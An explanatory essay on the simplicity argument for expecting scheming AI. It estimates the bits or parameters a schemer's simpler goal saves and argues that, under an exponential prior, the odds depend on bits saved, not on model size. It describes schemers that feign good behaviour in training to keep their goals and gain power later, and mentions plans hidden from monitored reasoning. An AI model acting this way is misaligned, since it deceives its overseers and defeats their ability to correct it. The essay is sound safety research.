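# Does a schemer's simpler goal matter? Bits saved against share of the model

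## Schemers, rival kinds of model and the simplicity argument

In AI safety research, a schemer is an AI model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, in service of a goal that reaches beyond the training episode. The worry is that ordinary training could produce a schemer by accident, and that it would look like a well-behaved model until it had a real chance to act on its own goal. One argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer can have a simpler goal than a well-behaved model, and training favors simple models. The strength of this argument depends heavily on how one measures the advantage in simplicity.

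The fullest treatment of the subject is *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considered a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level, that understands its own situation and has gone through standard training on varied real-world tasks. He gave about a 25% chance that such a model would be performing well in substantial part as a strategy for seeking power.

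### Four kinds of model that do well in training

A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable values called parameters; a trillion is a convenient round figure for a large model. During training, the network attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then shifts the parameters a little at a time toward behavior that scores better. An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to perform. Training does not penalize a model for ignoring everything that happens after the episode ends.

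Training acts on behavior, and several different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could result.

A training saint pursues the very thing that training rewards, which Carlsmith calls the specified goal. Here that means gold coins on the episode.

A misgeneralized model that does not game its training has a goal that differs from the specified goal but happened to coincide with it. If coins were the only gold objects around, a model that collects gold things in general scores as well as the saint. If developers then put both models where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, and still reward only coins, the saint keeps its high score and the other model goes for the cupcakes.

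A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands how its training works and aims at the reward itself, but only within the episode. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer at a widget company who likes getting good performance reviews, whereas the saint is like an engineer who likes making the right widgets. A model that instead pursues reward over all time has a reason to gain power later, and if it plays along in training for that reason, it is a schemer.

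A schemer also understands its training and aims at reward, but only as a means to another goal. In the most common version of the story, low reward leads SGD to modify the model, perhaps including its goals, while high reward leaves those goals largely intact. A model with a long-term goal then has a reason to score well until nobody can modify it any more. Carlsmith borrows a toy case in which a robot "wants" to reach location B while its training rewards reaching location A. The robot goes to A during training and to B afterwards. The same strategy would serve almost any long-term goal, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness.

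Carlsmith knew of no case of scheming that had arisen naturally by 2023. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, found a current language model reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions would shape later training. This kind of scheming requires such reasoning, but the model took the goals it was protecting to be its developers' own.

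All four kinds of model can earn high reward, and more demanding training does not separate all of them. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the edge of the screen. Moving the coin around corrects this. After enough changes of this kind, known as adversarial training, the models that still score well are those that fully understand what the developers are rewarding, and these include schemers. Carlsmith doubts that the scores would be exactly equal, since a schemer must use some computation on its strategy, but the simplicity argument starts from the assumption that they are.

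If reward does not decide between the candidates, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to land on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Hubinger gives the example of a network trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, which it could do by color or by shape. When researchers swap the colors, they find that the network learned color. One commenter, TurnTrout, attributed such results to the training images, whose small random crops preserve texture and destroy shape. Hubinger answered that data and inductive bias are both essential, and that specifying only one does not determine what a network will learn.

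### Bits, description length and priors

Bits are the natural unit for such a bias. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question or, equivalently, one halving of the possibilities. Writing down the results of ten fair coin flips takes ten bits, and any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. For twenty flips, that probability is about one in a million.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest specification of something in a given language. A million heads in a row has a short description ("heads, a million times"), while a typical run of a million flips has none much shorter than the full list. The standard formal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing on a chosen universal computer. Choosing a different computer changes the length by at most a constant, because any universal computer can imitate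 any other. Carlsmith is unsure when that constant can safely be ignored. The doubt is reasonable here, because a shift of a few hundred bits would be much larger than a difference of twenty bits between two goals.

A prior is a probability distribution over possibilities before the evidence comes in. Under an exponential prior, each extra bit of description length halves the probability, so P is proportional to 2^-K, where K is the description length in bits. One reason to take this form seriously comes from writing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular K-bit program is 2^-K, and a particular program twenty bits longer is about a million times less likely.

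In training, the possibilities are the algorithms a network might implement, and the evidence is that the algorithm earns high reward. Carlsmith mentions a theorem, the Levin bound, that seems to connect an algorithm's simplicity to its probability. If one draws a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a function f is at most 2^(-K(f)+c), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f and c is a constant that does not depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that this result is nearly trivial, because one can use any distribution to write a code that gives short names to the functions it makes probable. The bound is also only an upper limit, so simple functions can still be improbable.

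If "simpler" only means "more probable beforehand", then the claim that training favors simpler goals is true by definition and predicts nothing. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity and asks for an independent measure. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, since parameters are a resource that SGD demonstrably has to work with. Converting between the two measures requires a further assumption, and Carlsmith's toy calculation assumes one parameter per bit.

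### Hubinger's sum and the argument built on it

To compare the kinds of model, Hubinger treats a model as three parts and adds up their complexity:

K(model) = K(world model) + K(optimization procedure) + K(goal)

The world model represents how the world works, including concepts such as coins, honesty and reward. The optimization procedure works out how to achieve a given goal, which is stored separately. Every kind of model that does well on hard tasks needs to understand the world and to plan, so Hubinger takes the world model and the optimization procedure to be essentially the same in all of them, with only the goal varying. Hubinger does not expect real networks to divide up so neatly, but treats the sum as a simplification whose conclusions should still apply to them.

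Hubinger illustrates what the goal slot could contain with three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ shares God's values, so his slot has to contain everything that God wants. Martin Luther aims to do whatever the Bible says, so his slot needs only a reliable reference to the Bible. Blaise Pascal, who stands for the schemer, follows the Bible to stay out of hell while caring about something else, so his slot can contain any long-term goal. As what developers ask for grows more complicated, Christ's and Luther's goals take more bits to specify, but Pascal's does not. Carlsmith sees no clear line between holding a value directly and referring to it, and drops that distinction. In a comment that Carlsmith reproduces, Hubinger says the comparison that matters is between a model that aims at human approval and a schemer.

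Hubinger represents each class by its simplest member. This is a reasonable shortcut under an exponential prior, because the probability of a class is the sum of 2^-K over all its goals and the simplest goal contributes the largest term. But the shortcut leaves out the other goals, and about a thousand goals that are each ten bits longer than the simplest one have as much total probability as the simplest one alone. Schemers have the most goals of any class, so if anything the shortcut understates their share.

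With the sum in place, the simplicity argument runs as follows.

1. Models of all four kinds can earn equally high reward, so reward does not settle which kind training produces.
2. Among models that earn equal reward, training favors the simpler ones.
3. The world model and the optimization procedure cost about the same in every kind of model, so differences in simplicity come from the goals.
4. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, whereas the goals of the other kinds of model have to match or closely track what training rewards.
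5. The simplest goal that motivates scheming is therefore probably simpler than the simplest goal open to the other kinds.
6. Other things equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

Several of these steps are open to challenge. Step 2 assumes that training reaches much the same simple solution whatever path it takes, a view Hubinger leaned toward only slightly. Step 5 is persuasive if the specified goal is something like acting in accordance with human values, but much less so if it is collecting gold coins on the episode. Robert Kirk objected to step 3 in the comments on Hubinger's talk, arguing that a schemer has to represent the training objective in full to play along with it. If that representation is already in the world model, a well-behaved model's goal can simply refer to it, and the difference in complexity is only that between two references. Carlsmith reasons the same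 way, which is a large part of why the resulting estimates of the saving are so small.

Carlsmith also draws out the prediction that if training selects very hard for simple goals and the path it takes does not matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be to maximize hydrogen, even if training was about gold coins and never involved hydrogen. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, and they fit poorly with the usual accounts, in which a schemer's goal grows out of something that mattered during training.

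Researchers still make the simplicity argument, but more cautiously. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) lists simplicity among the priors that may favor schemers, but applies it equally to fitness-seekers, a class that includes reward seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) also counts the simplicity of reward-seeking as a reason to expect it.

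How large a schemer's simplicity advantage seems depends on the unit of measurement. Hubinger measures in bits. Hubinger thinks developers might close a 10-bit gap in favor of schemers with a fairly modest technique, but might have to reshape training fundamentally to close a 10,000-bit gap. Carlsmith compares the saving from a simpler goal with the size of the whole model and concludes that it may be quite small. One of Carlsmith's toy calculations uses a saving of 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the same 50 bits make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as probable as its rival.

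## How many bits or parameters a goal takes

Carlsmith estimated that a schemer could save at most about a million parameters, or at most 50 bits, by having a simpler goal. The estimates differ so much because the first is an upper limit on what a network uses to store a concept such as honesty, while the second is an upper limit on what it uses to pick out a concept it already holds and make that concept its goal.

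### The cost of storing a concept

Carlsmith started from OpenAI's GPT-4, which seems able to represent a very large number of complicated human concepts, plausibly including honesty, helpfulness and reward, with something like a trillion parameters. Those parameters also have to do everything else that GPT-4 does, so no single concept can take up a great many of them. He had first heard this kind of argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

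He supposed that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 of them. One percent is ten billion parameters, or at most a million per concept. He then assumed that the schemer's goal takes only one parameter. A schemer that does not have to represent honesty in its goal therefore saves at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

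Carlsmith calls this conservative, and in one respect it clearly is. He notes that an unabridged Webster's dictionary has about 500,000 words. If a model knows that many such concepts, each gets 20,000 parameters, and the saving falls to one fifty-millionth of the model.

Other steps are looser. Dividing a budget by the number of concepts gives an average, which is a ceiling for honesty only if honesty takes no more parameters than the average concept in its group. The developers' intended goal may also combine several concepts. Following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way involves at least four, so its ceiling would be about four million parameters. The division also assigns each parameter to one concept, but a network could use the same parameters for many. Honesty might then draw on far more than a million parameters, but removing it would free far fewer, because the rest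 would still be used for other concepts. Even if the ceiling were too low by a factor of a hundred, the saving would be only one ten-thousandth of the model.

Carlsmith adds that the saving would be an even smaller share of larger future models. That follows if storing honesty takes as many parameters in a model of ten trillion parameters as in a model of one trillion. But the saving would then still be a million parameters, and its share would fall to a ten-millionth only because the rest of the model grew.

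### Why every model pays for the concept

Carlsmith himself raises a more basic problem with the estimate. If its developers reward honest answers, a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, so the million parameters appear on both sides of the comparison.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the relevant measure is the goal's complexity given a good world model, since aligned and deceptive models both need such a world model to score well. Carlsmith adopts their measure.

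How much complexity remains depends on the goal. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all the difficulty is in modeling the world that produced the text. Once a model can do that, the goal of minimizing prediction error should be almost trivial to encode, and they judge it about as simple as the simplest possible long-term goals. A schemer may therefore save no complexity compared with a model that has this goal.

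Hubinger and colleagues add that a predictor must also settle which stream of data it is predicting, such as whatever appears on a certain set of websites between 2015 and 2022. They call this its "camera". A deceptive model need not store this camera in its parameters, because it can work out at run time which predictions will serve it best. But it needs its own camera to track how well its real goal is being met, such as a count of the world's paperclips. They expect the comparison to depend on which camera is simpler, and they suggest that developers collect training data as straightforwardly as possible to keep the honest predictor's camera simple.

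For a goal such as satisfying human preferences, however, they expect a gap even given a perfect world model, because the goal has to specify how to compute human preferences from base facts about the world. A model that merely refers to human preferences needs fewer bits, but it may still need many to describe where those preferences are in the world model. They don't estimate how many. Carlsmith says he is confused about why predicting the next token should be importantly simpler than getting reward on the episode. His doubt seems fair, since both goals refer to a score that the training process computes.

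### The cost of pointing at a concept

Once a model has a concept, it needs only the parameters that turn the concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of beauty in what is imperfect, impermanent and incomplete. Wabi-sabi is presumably harder to represent, but it is much less clear that a model with both concepts would need meaningfully more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure, leaving aside how hard each is to achieve. He finds it very plausible that the number of extra parameters is extremely small, because SGD may be able to reuse the parameters that represent a concept when it makes the concept guide behavior.

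Hubinger calls the link a pointer. The goal slot contains something like "go for that", where "that" refers to an entry in the world model. In this picture, it isn't obvious why pointing to a complicated concept should take more bits or parameters than pointing to a simple one, since "go for that" is equally short either way.

Carlsmith considers one way a pointer to a simpler concept could itself be simpler. A model might keep its concepts in a numbered database, ordered from fewest parameters to most, and point to a concept by giving its number. In his example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is the 15th entry, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is the 125,355th. Larger numbers take more bits to write, about 4 for 15 and 17 for 125,355. Wabi-sabi therefore takes nearly 10,000 more parameters to store but only 13 more bits to point at.

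In *Sticky goals* (2022), Hubinger argues that creating a pointer to the training objective gets harder as the objective gets more complex, whereas making a model's existing goals long-term is about equally hard whatever the objective. He therefore expects training to favor deception once objectives are complex enough. But if pointers are like database addresses, the difficulty of creating one grows slowly. The length of an address rises with the logarithm of the location, so an objective a thousand times further down the list needs only about ten more bits.

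Real networks may not work like a database. Interpretability researchers often find that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers the layer computes as the network runs. A pointer to such a concept might be a list of weights, one for each unit in the layer. In a layer of 10,000 units, pleasure and wabi-sabi would each take 10,000 weights. Both pointers would be much longer than 17 bits, and choosing the simpler concept would save nothing.

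Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the database picture, and says it doesn't explain why concepts that take few parameters to store should also take few to point at. He therefore ignores storage and counts only the parameters needed for pointing. A schemer's wider choice of goals then helps because SGD can settle on whichever goal takes the fewest parameters to point at. He thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument if we consider only the finished models and not how training reached them.

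To estimate the size of the advantage, he supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, that could become goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so a reasonably efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. He assumes that the simplest non-schemer goal that earns maximum reward has a pointer of about average length, and that each bit takes one parameter. Even if the schemer's pointer took no parameters, its simpler goal would save at most about 50.

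### Checking the fifty bits

Two to the fiftieth is a generous number of concepts, about a thousand times the number of parameters in the model. The model therefore cannot store each concept separately, and most of them must be combinations such as "gold coins at the bottom of the sea". Carlsmith remarks that the precise number does not matter much, and he is right, because the length of an address grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. An address would take about 13 bits with the 10,000 concepts of his storage estimate, about 19 with the dictionary's 500,000 words, and about 40 with a trillion things.

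The pointer may be shorter than the average length assumed. If a model's most familiar concepts come first in the list, ordinary words take up only a tiny part of it, at the start, and a goal that one dictionary word can name has a pointer of at most 19 bits. A schemer can't save more than the full length of the pointer it replaces, so replacing such a goal saves at most 19 bits, not 50.

Non-schemers also have some choice of goal. In Hubinger's Bible analogy, Luther could follow any of several equivalent copies of the Bible. Suppose the 2^50 concepts are in random order and 1,000 of them would serve as the goal of a non-schemer that gets maximum reward. The earliest of the thousand will be about a thousandth of the way down the list, so a pointer to it takes about 40 bits. If a tenth of all concepts could motivate scheming, the earliest of those will be around location 10, and a pointer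 to it takes about 3 bits, so the schemer saves about 37 bits.

This number is the logarithm of the ratio of suitable schemer goals to suitable non-schemer goals. If the order of the list is random, the simplicity of the best goal in each class depends only on how many goals the class has. The simplicity argument then adds nothing to the observation that schemers have more goals to choose from. It is a separate argument only if something other than chance determines which concepts come early in the list.

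The pointer to a non-schemer's goal may also be longer than the goal's common name suggests. "Reward" is an ordinary word, but training has to select one exact meaning of it. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger said that a model could conceive of its reward signal as, for example, the mathematical value of the reward function or the value held in certain transistors. He thought a model was fairly unlikely to literally care about the reward signal, because the signal is usually complex to specify in terms of the agent's environment.

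Pointing at the developers' wishes raises the same difficulty. The model might settle on whatever a certain human says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. These usually agree, but adversarial training eventually separates them. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, which works until a human raises the duckling. If a thousand readings of "reward" fit the ordinary cases and only one survives adversarial training, singling it out takes ten more bits than the word alone, so a 19-bit word becomes a 29-bit goal. A goal that combines several concepts could take more than 50 bits if the model has no single entry for the combination.

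The rate of one parameter per bit is a convenient assumption with little support. Computers commonly store a parameter as a 16-bit number, so one parameter might hold several bits of a pointer. But a network that spreads 50 bits over a list of 10,000 weights uses 200 parameters per bit. At that rate, saving 50 bits saves 10,000 parameters, or a hundred-millionth of the model.

### The database example in bits

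Carlsmith also places the competing goals in his imaginary database. The specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward on the episode is at 35,364. If there are any schemer-like goals among locations 1 to 100, he writes, it will be simpler to point at one of those. He does not convert the locations into bits, but the conversion takes only a logarithm:

log2(12,634) ≈ 13.6

log2(35,364) ≈ 15.1

log2(100) ≈ 6.6

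A schemer whose goal is at location 100 therefore saves about 7 bits compared with a training saint and about 8.5 bits compared with a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The savings depend only on the ratio of the locations. The specified goal is about 126 times as far down the list as the schemer's, and 126 is close to 2^7. Under an exponential prior, the odds in favor of the schemer's goal would also be about 126 to 1. If the schemer's goal were at location 1, its pointer would take zero bits, and the schemer would save the full 13.6 and 15.1 bits.

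These figures assume that a pointer to location n takes log2(n) bits, which is slightly too few. The code has to show where one pointer ends and the next begins, and no code that does this can use only log2(n) bits for every location n. One way to fix this is to add the same number of bits to every pointer. With 2^50 locations, about five extra bits are enough, and the savings remain 7 and 8.5 bits because every pointer grows by the same amount.

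The Elias gamma code, a standard way of writing whole numbers, instead puts a run of zeros in front of each number to show how many digits follow, which nearly doubles its length. The schemer's pointer (location 100) takes 13 bits, the saint's (location 12,634) takes 27 and the reward seeker's (location 35,364) takes 31, so the schemer saves 14 bits against the saint and 18 against the reward seeker. Ordinary computer memory gives every location an address of the same length. In that case every pointer takes 50 bits, and the schemer saves nothing.

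So the same database gives savings of 0 to 18 bits for a schemer's goal at location 100, depending on the code. The 50-bit ceiling varies somewhat less. A code could give one favored goal a 1-bit pointer and reach every other concept with 51 bits, a difference of exactly 50. But there would have to be some reason to favor that goal over 10^15 others.

### Short names for what a model uses often

One principled way to choose a code is to make the total length of everything written in it as small as possible. That means giving short names to things that come up often. For a network that works like a compact program, with internal names for its concepts and functions, the best length for a name follows from how often the program refers to the thing:

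length of the pointer to x ≈ -log2(references to x / all references)

A concept that accounts for one reference in a thousand has a pointer of about 10 bits, and one that accounts for one in a million needs about 20, because each halving of use adds a bit. The database picture is the special case where the nth most used concept comes up 1/n as often as the most used one, which is roughly true of words in ordinary text. The formula then gives log2(n) bits plus a constant for the nth concept.

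The references that count are those inside the network's own program, not appearances of a word in the training text or uses of the concept while the network runs. A good code also uses context. In arithmetic, a number is likely to follow a plus sign, so a code can encode numbers in fewer bits there. The code length of x is then -log2 P(x | what came before).

The number of bits a goal takes could depend heavily on context, because what counts is how short the concept's name is in the part of the program that says what to pursue. Human writing is full of characters who pursue pleasure, money, approval or safety, and a model trained on it has to represent those pursuits. Hardly any characters pursue hydrogen. If the code for the model's own goal resembles the code it uses for the goals of the people it models, then hydrogen would take many bits to specify as a goal, while approval and honesty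 would take fairly few. This is speculative, but it illustrates how a goal can be simple by the standards of physics and still have a long pointer.

A combination of concepts can also have a name of its own. Suppose a procedure has four parts, each with a 15-bit name. Spelling it out takes 60 bits. If the procedure is well known, however, the model has probably formed a concept of the whole and can use that concept's name instead. Even if the procedure is only one of the trillion most notable things in the world, singling it out takes log2(10^12), or about 40 bits. Describing a procedure in public often enough for models to learn it from their training text could therefore reduce the number of bits later models need to adopt it. A goal with several parts, such as being helpful, harmless and honest, can get a name in the same way. AI companies and their critics have written a great deal about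 that combination, so a recent model may well have a single short name for it.

The weak form of what some call the salience hypothesis is that the relative simplicity of two goals depends on the training data, because the data affect which concepts the network's program refers to most. The strong form is that doubling the number of training examples that require a concept shortens the pointer to that concept by one bit. An intermediate form limits this to new examples that use the concept in new ways.

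Under the proposed mechanism, more examples involving a concept shorten its name indirectly. They lead the network to develop that part of its world model in more detail, the added detail refers to the concept more often, and concepts referred to more often get shorter names. More varied examples have the same effect because they require more kinds of reasoning about the concept. But references may not grow in proportion to examples, so the strong form of the claim is the most doubtful.

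Even so, it gives a sense of scale. Developers would have to multiply the examples that require the specified goal by about 126 to cancel the 7-bit saving in the database example, and by about 350 to cancel the 8.5 bits for reward on the episode. These increases are large but at least conceivable, because developers choose how much training data to devote to a subject. Cancelling a 50-bit saving would take a factor of about 10^15, which is not conceivable.

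Carlsmith suggests that humans find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered much more in the environment where humans evolved. If the concepts that matter in training also become simpler to pursue, this favors the specified goal and reward on the episode, which matter in training more than almost anything else. It can also favor particular schemers. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting gold over all time, and gold is as salient to this schemer as to a training saint. Both goals would then point to gold and differ mainly in whether they cover "this episode" or "all time". That difference is probably worth a few bits at most, and it is hard to say which goal it makes simpler.

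The formula makes the strong assumption that a network's program is about as short as it can be and refers to its concepts through pointers. Current networks seem to consist more of overlapping circuits and interpolation between examples, and may have no clear counterpart to a pointer. The formula is best treated as a limiting case, in which training selects for little besides simplicity.

### If the world model is tiny

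All these pointer estimates are based on a world model that already contains honesty, reward and much else. In an exchange with Robert Kirk in the comments under *Sticky goals*, Hubinger described a case in which the world model lacks these concepts and the saving is large.

Kirk first objected, as he had in response to the talk, that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training objective. Hubinger answered that the schemer needs the pointer only in its activations, which are temporary, whereas a model that actually aims at the objective needs it in its weights, the stored parameters. A measure of simplicity that counts only the stored description ignores what the model works out as it runs, however long that takes. When someone at the 2022 talk asked whether a schemer is strictly more complex because it has to model the training process on top of its own goal, Hubinger likewise answered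 that it has to do more computation, but its weights need not be more complex.

Kirk had two replies. Working out the developers' goals at every decision looks inefficient, and a network under pressure to perform might do better to store the result in its weights. More importantly, any procedure a schemer can use to work out what its developers want is also available to a well-behaved model, whose goal could simply be a pointer to the procedure's output. Kirk thought "Do what the training process incentivizes" was about as simple as the schemer's arbitrary goal. If so, the saving again shrinks to the difference between two short pointers.

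After a conversation with Hubinger, Kirk reported being persuaded that the simplest model that does well would probably not contain a library of human concepts. Its world model might be little more than a model of physics, and its optimization procedure would work out everything else at run time, including that people exist and what they reward. This argument assumes that the result of training doesn't depend on the path it takes, and that simplicity is the only bias.

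In such a model, a schemer's weights need to encode only a simple goal, because the model can work out by reasoning that power and playing along with training are useful. A well-behaved model has no stored concept of honesty or reward for its goal to refer to. Hubinger argued that its weights therefore have to encode the training objective in full for the model to aim at it reliably.

To store Kirk's short rule, "pursue whatever the training process rewards", a well-behaved model with only physics to draw on would have to define the training process exactly, in physical terms that distinguish it from everything else in the universe. A schemer never has to define the training process, because it comes across the process while planning, as an obstacle to its own goal. This seems the best reason to think that Hubinger's conclusion survives the objection, although it leaves open how long the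 rule would be.

On this view, only the well-behaved model has to store a concept such as honesty, so the space the concept takes up has to be counted. Carlsmith left it out because every model would need it. His ceiling of a million parameters does not apply directly, because it came from a model that stores thousands of concepts and can describe each in terms of the others. A definition of honesty in terms of particles might well be longer, though Kirk gives no figure. If the whole program consists of some physics, a search procedure and a goal, a fully specified objective could make up most of its length, and the saving would then be large as a share of the program too.

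There is good reason to doubt that training produces models like this. Working out human society from physics on every run would take vastly more computation than any network has. Hubinger himself noted in 2022 that a network's size sets a hard cap on how long it can compute. Language models also behave as though they store a great many concepts, which was Carlsmith's starting point. Selecting for short descriptions with almost no limit on running time would produce the tiny world model, but SGD works under a tight limit.

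A less extreme version is easier to believe. A model may store nearly every ordinary concept but not the exact thing its developers reward, especially if they reward compliance with a long and detailed set of rules. It would then need pointers to many concepts and some way to combine them. An objective built from twenty concepts at 15 bits each would take 300 bits, not counting the rules for combining them, and a schemer with a one-concept goal would save most of that.

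Hubinger's expectations are compatible with savings of this size. A commenter on the 2022 talk asked how much his estimate would change if developers applied two or four times as much optimization pressure against deception. Hubinger answered that this was only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap between deceptive and non-deceptive models were that small, in either direction, for almost any training setup.

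In the table below, the shares refer to a model with a trillion parameters, at one parameter per bit.

| Estimate | Saving for the schemer | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: storing one concept, if the model knows 10,000 | at most 999,999 parameters | 1 in a million |
| The same, if the model knows 500,000 concepts | about 20,000 parameters | 1 in 50 million |
| Spelling out an objective of twenty concepts at 15 bits each | somewhat under 300 bits | about 1 in 3.5 billion |
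| Carlsmith: pointing at one of 2^50 concepts | at most 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion |
| Pointing at one of a trillion things | at most 40 bits | 1 in 25 billion |
| Pointing at one of 500,000 dictionary words | at most 19 bits | about 1 in 50 billion |
| Database example: reward at 35,364, schemer's goal at 100 | about 8.5 bits | about 1 in 120 billion |
| Database example: specified goal at 12,634, schemer's goal at 100 | about 7 bits | about 1 in 140 billion |
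| Addresses of equal length | none | none |
| Hubinger and colleagues: predicting the next token | little or none | little or none |
| Tiny world model, as Kirk reports it from Hubinger | the full length of the training objective, with no figure | possibly most of the program's length |

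## Why the rest of the model cancels out under an exponential prior

If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, the odds between a schemer and a rival depend only on the number of bits saved. The size of the model makes the savings a tiny share of the total, but it has no effect on these odds.

### The cancellation

Hubinger's sum splits a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal. Let W, O and G be the lengths of these parts in bits. Under an exponential prior, the probability of a model is

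P(model) = C × 2^-(W + O + G)

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities of all models add up to 1. Suppose a schemer's goal takes G_s bits and a rival's goal takes G_r bits. If both have the same world model and optimization procedure, then

P(schemer) / P(rival) = 2^-(W + O + G_s) / 2^-(W + O + G_r) = 2^(G_r - G_s)

C, W and O appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Reward does not change the ratio either, because the simplicity argument assumes that both models score equally well.

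For example, suppose the world model and the optimization procedure together take a trillion bits, the schemer's goal takes 7 bits and a training saint's goal takes 14. Written out as decimals, both models' prior probabilities begin with about 301 billion zeros, and the schemer's has about two fewer. That difference is a tiny share of the zeros, but it makes the schemer 128 times as probable. If the shared parts took only a billion bits, each probability would begin with about 301 million zeros, and the schemer would still be 128 times as probable.

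Coin flips work the same way. Suppose one player needs a trillion flips to land in a set order, followed by 7 more, and another needs the same trillion followed by 14 more. Both will almost certainly fail. But if the trillion do land correctly, the first player has a 1 in 128 chance of finishing the sequence, and the second has a 1 in 16,384 chance. The debate about schemers concerns models that already understand the world and can plan, which is like starting after the trillion flips have landed correctly.

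The rest of the model cancels out even if different models have different world models. Training might produce any of many world models that are good enough for high reward. Each could belong to a schemer or to a rival, and if the schemer's goal saves the same number of bits in every such pair, the overall odds equal the odds in each pair. If the saving varies, the overall odds are a weighted average of the odds in the pairs. Suppose the schemer's goal saves nothing in half of the world models and 20 bits in the other half, while the rival's goal always takes the same number of bits. The average saving is 10 bits, which would give odds of about a thousand to one. The actual odds are about 500,000 to one, because the pairs with the 20-bit saving dominate the average.

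Carlsmith effectively cancels W himself when he leaves out the bits needed to store a concept such as honesty, since every model needs them. That leaves a saving of at most 50 bits. He then divides the 50 bits by the capacity of the whole model, which brings the size of the shared parts back in through the denominator. Under an exponential prior, there is no reason to do this division.

His larger estimate would also matter regardless of the model's size. If a schemer could do without the million parameters for honesty, and each counted as one bit, the odds in its favor would be a number with about 301,000 digits, even though the saving is only a millionth of the model.

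The same arithmetic makes the assumption of shared parts very strict. If a schemer's planning takes 7 more bits than a saint's, that cancels a 7-bit saving on the goal, even though 7 bits are a tiny part of a trillion-bit description.

### Odds and shares side by side

The table converts several savings into odds under an exponential prior, and into shares of the model at one parameter per bit. The savings of about 7 and 8.5 bits come from Carlsmith's imaginary database, in which the schemer's goal is at location 100. The 50-bit figure is his upper limit on the number of bits a pointer needs.

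| Bits saved by the schemer | Odds in its favor | Share of a billion-parameter model | Share of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| about 7 | about 126 to 1 | about 1 in 140 million | about 1 in 140 billion |
| about 8.5 | about 354 to 1 | about 1 in 120 million | about 1 in 120 billion |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 billion |
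| 50 | about 10^15 to 1 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20 billion |

Making the model a thousand times larger divides each saving's share of the model by a thousand but doesn't change the odds. Saving just a few bits can also make one outcome nearly certain. If a schemer and a saint were the only candidates, saving 1 bit would give the schemer a probability of 67%, and saving 7 bits would give it more than 99%.

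Bits from different sources add up, so a saving on the goal can be outweighed. If some other feature of training made schemers a thousand times less likely, that would be a penalty of about 10 bits, and the odds would still be about 8 to 1 against a schemer with a 7-bit saving.

In his 2022 talk, Hubinger used this approach to assess someone's suggestion to read a model's written reasoning and train against any deception found there. He guessed that this would gain about two bits. It would rule out schemers whose plans are visible in the text, but the simplest schemer that keeps its plans out of the text is probably only slightly more complex. Two bits would cut odds of 126 to 1 to about 32 to 1, but would hardly matter against odds of 10^15 to 1.

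### Where the exponential comes from

The halving per bit comes from imagining a computer that reads a program from a long tape on which every bit is a coin flip. The computer stops reading at the end of the program, so the later flips can land any way.

A shorter program therefore leaves more bits free. On a tape of 100 bits, a 60-bit program leaves 40 free, so 2^40 different tapes contain it. An 80-bit program leaves 20 free, so 2^20 tapes contain it. The shorter program is 2^20 (about a million) times as probable. On a tape of 1,000 bits, the counts are 2^940 and 2^920, and the ratio is still 2^20. The tape length cancels, just as the world model did. If the tape stands for the capacity of a network, extra capacity gives both programs the same number of additional free bits.

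A larger network also gives every program more places to appear. Suppose a program of K bits could appear anywhere in a random string of N bits. It has about N places to start, and the chance at each is 2^-K, so the chance that it appears somewhere is about N × 2^-K, provided this number is small. A larger N therefore raises the chance by the same factor for short and long programs, and the ratio between their chances does not change.

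The formula breaks down for very short programs. A trillion random bits contain any given 30-bit pattern about 900 times on average, so shortening the pattern to 20 bits barely changes the chance that it appears. But a capable model's program includes its world model and optimization procedure, which makes it far too long to appear by chance.

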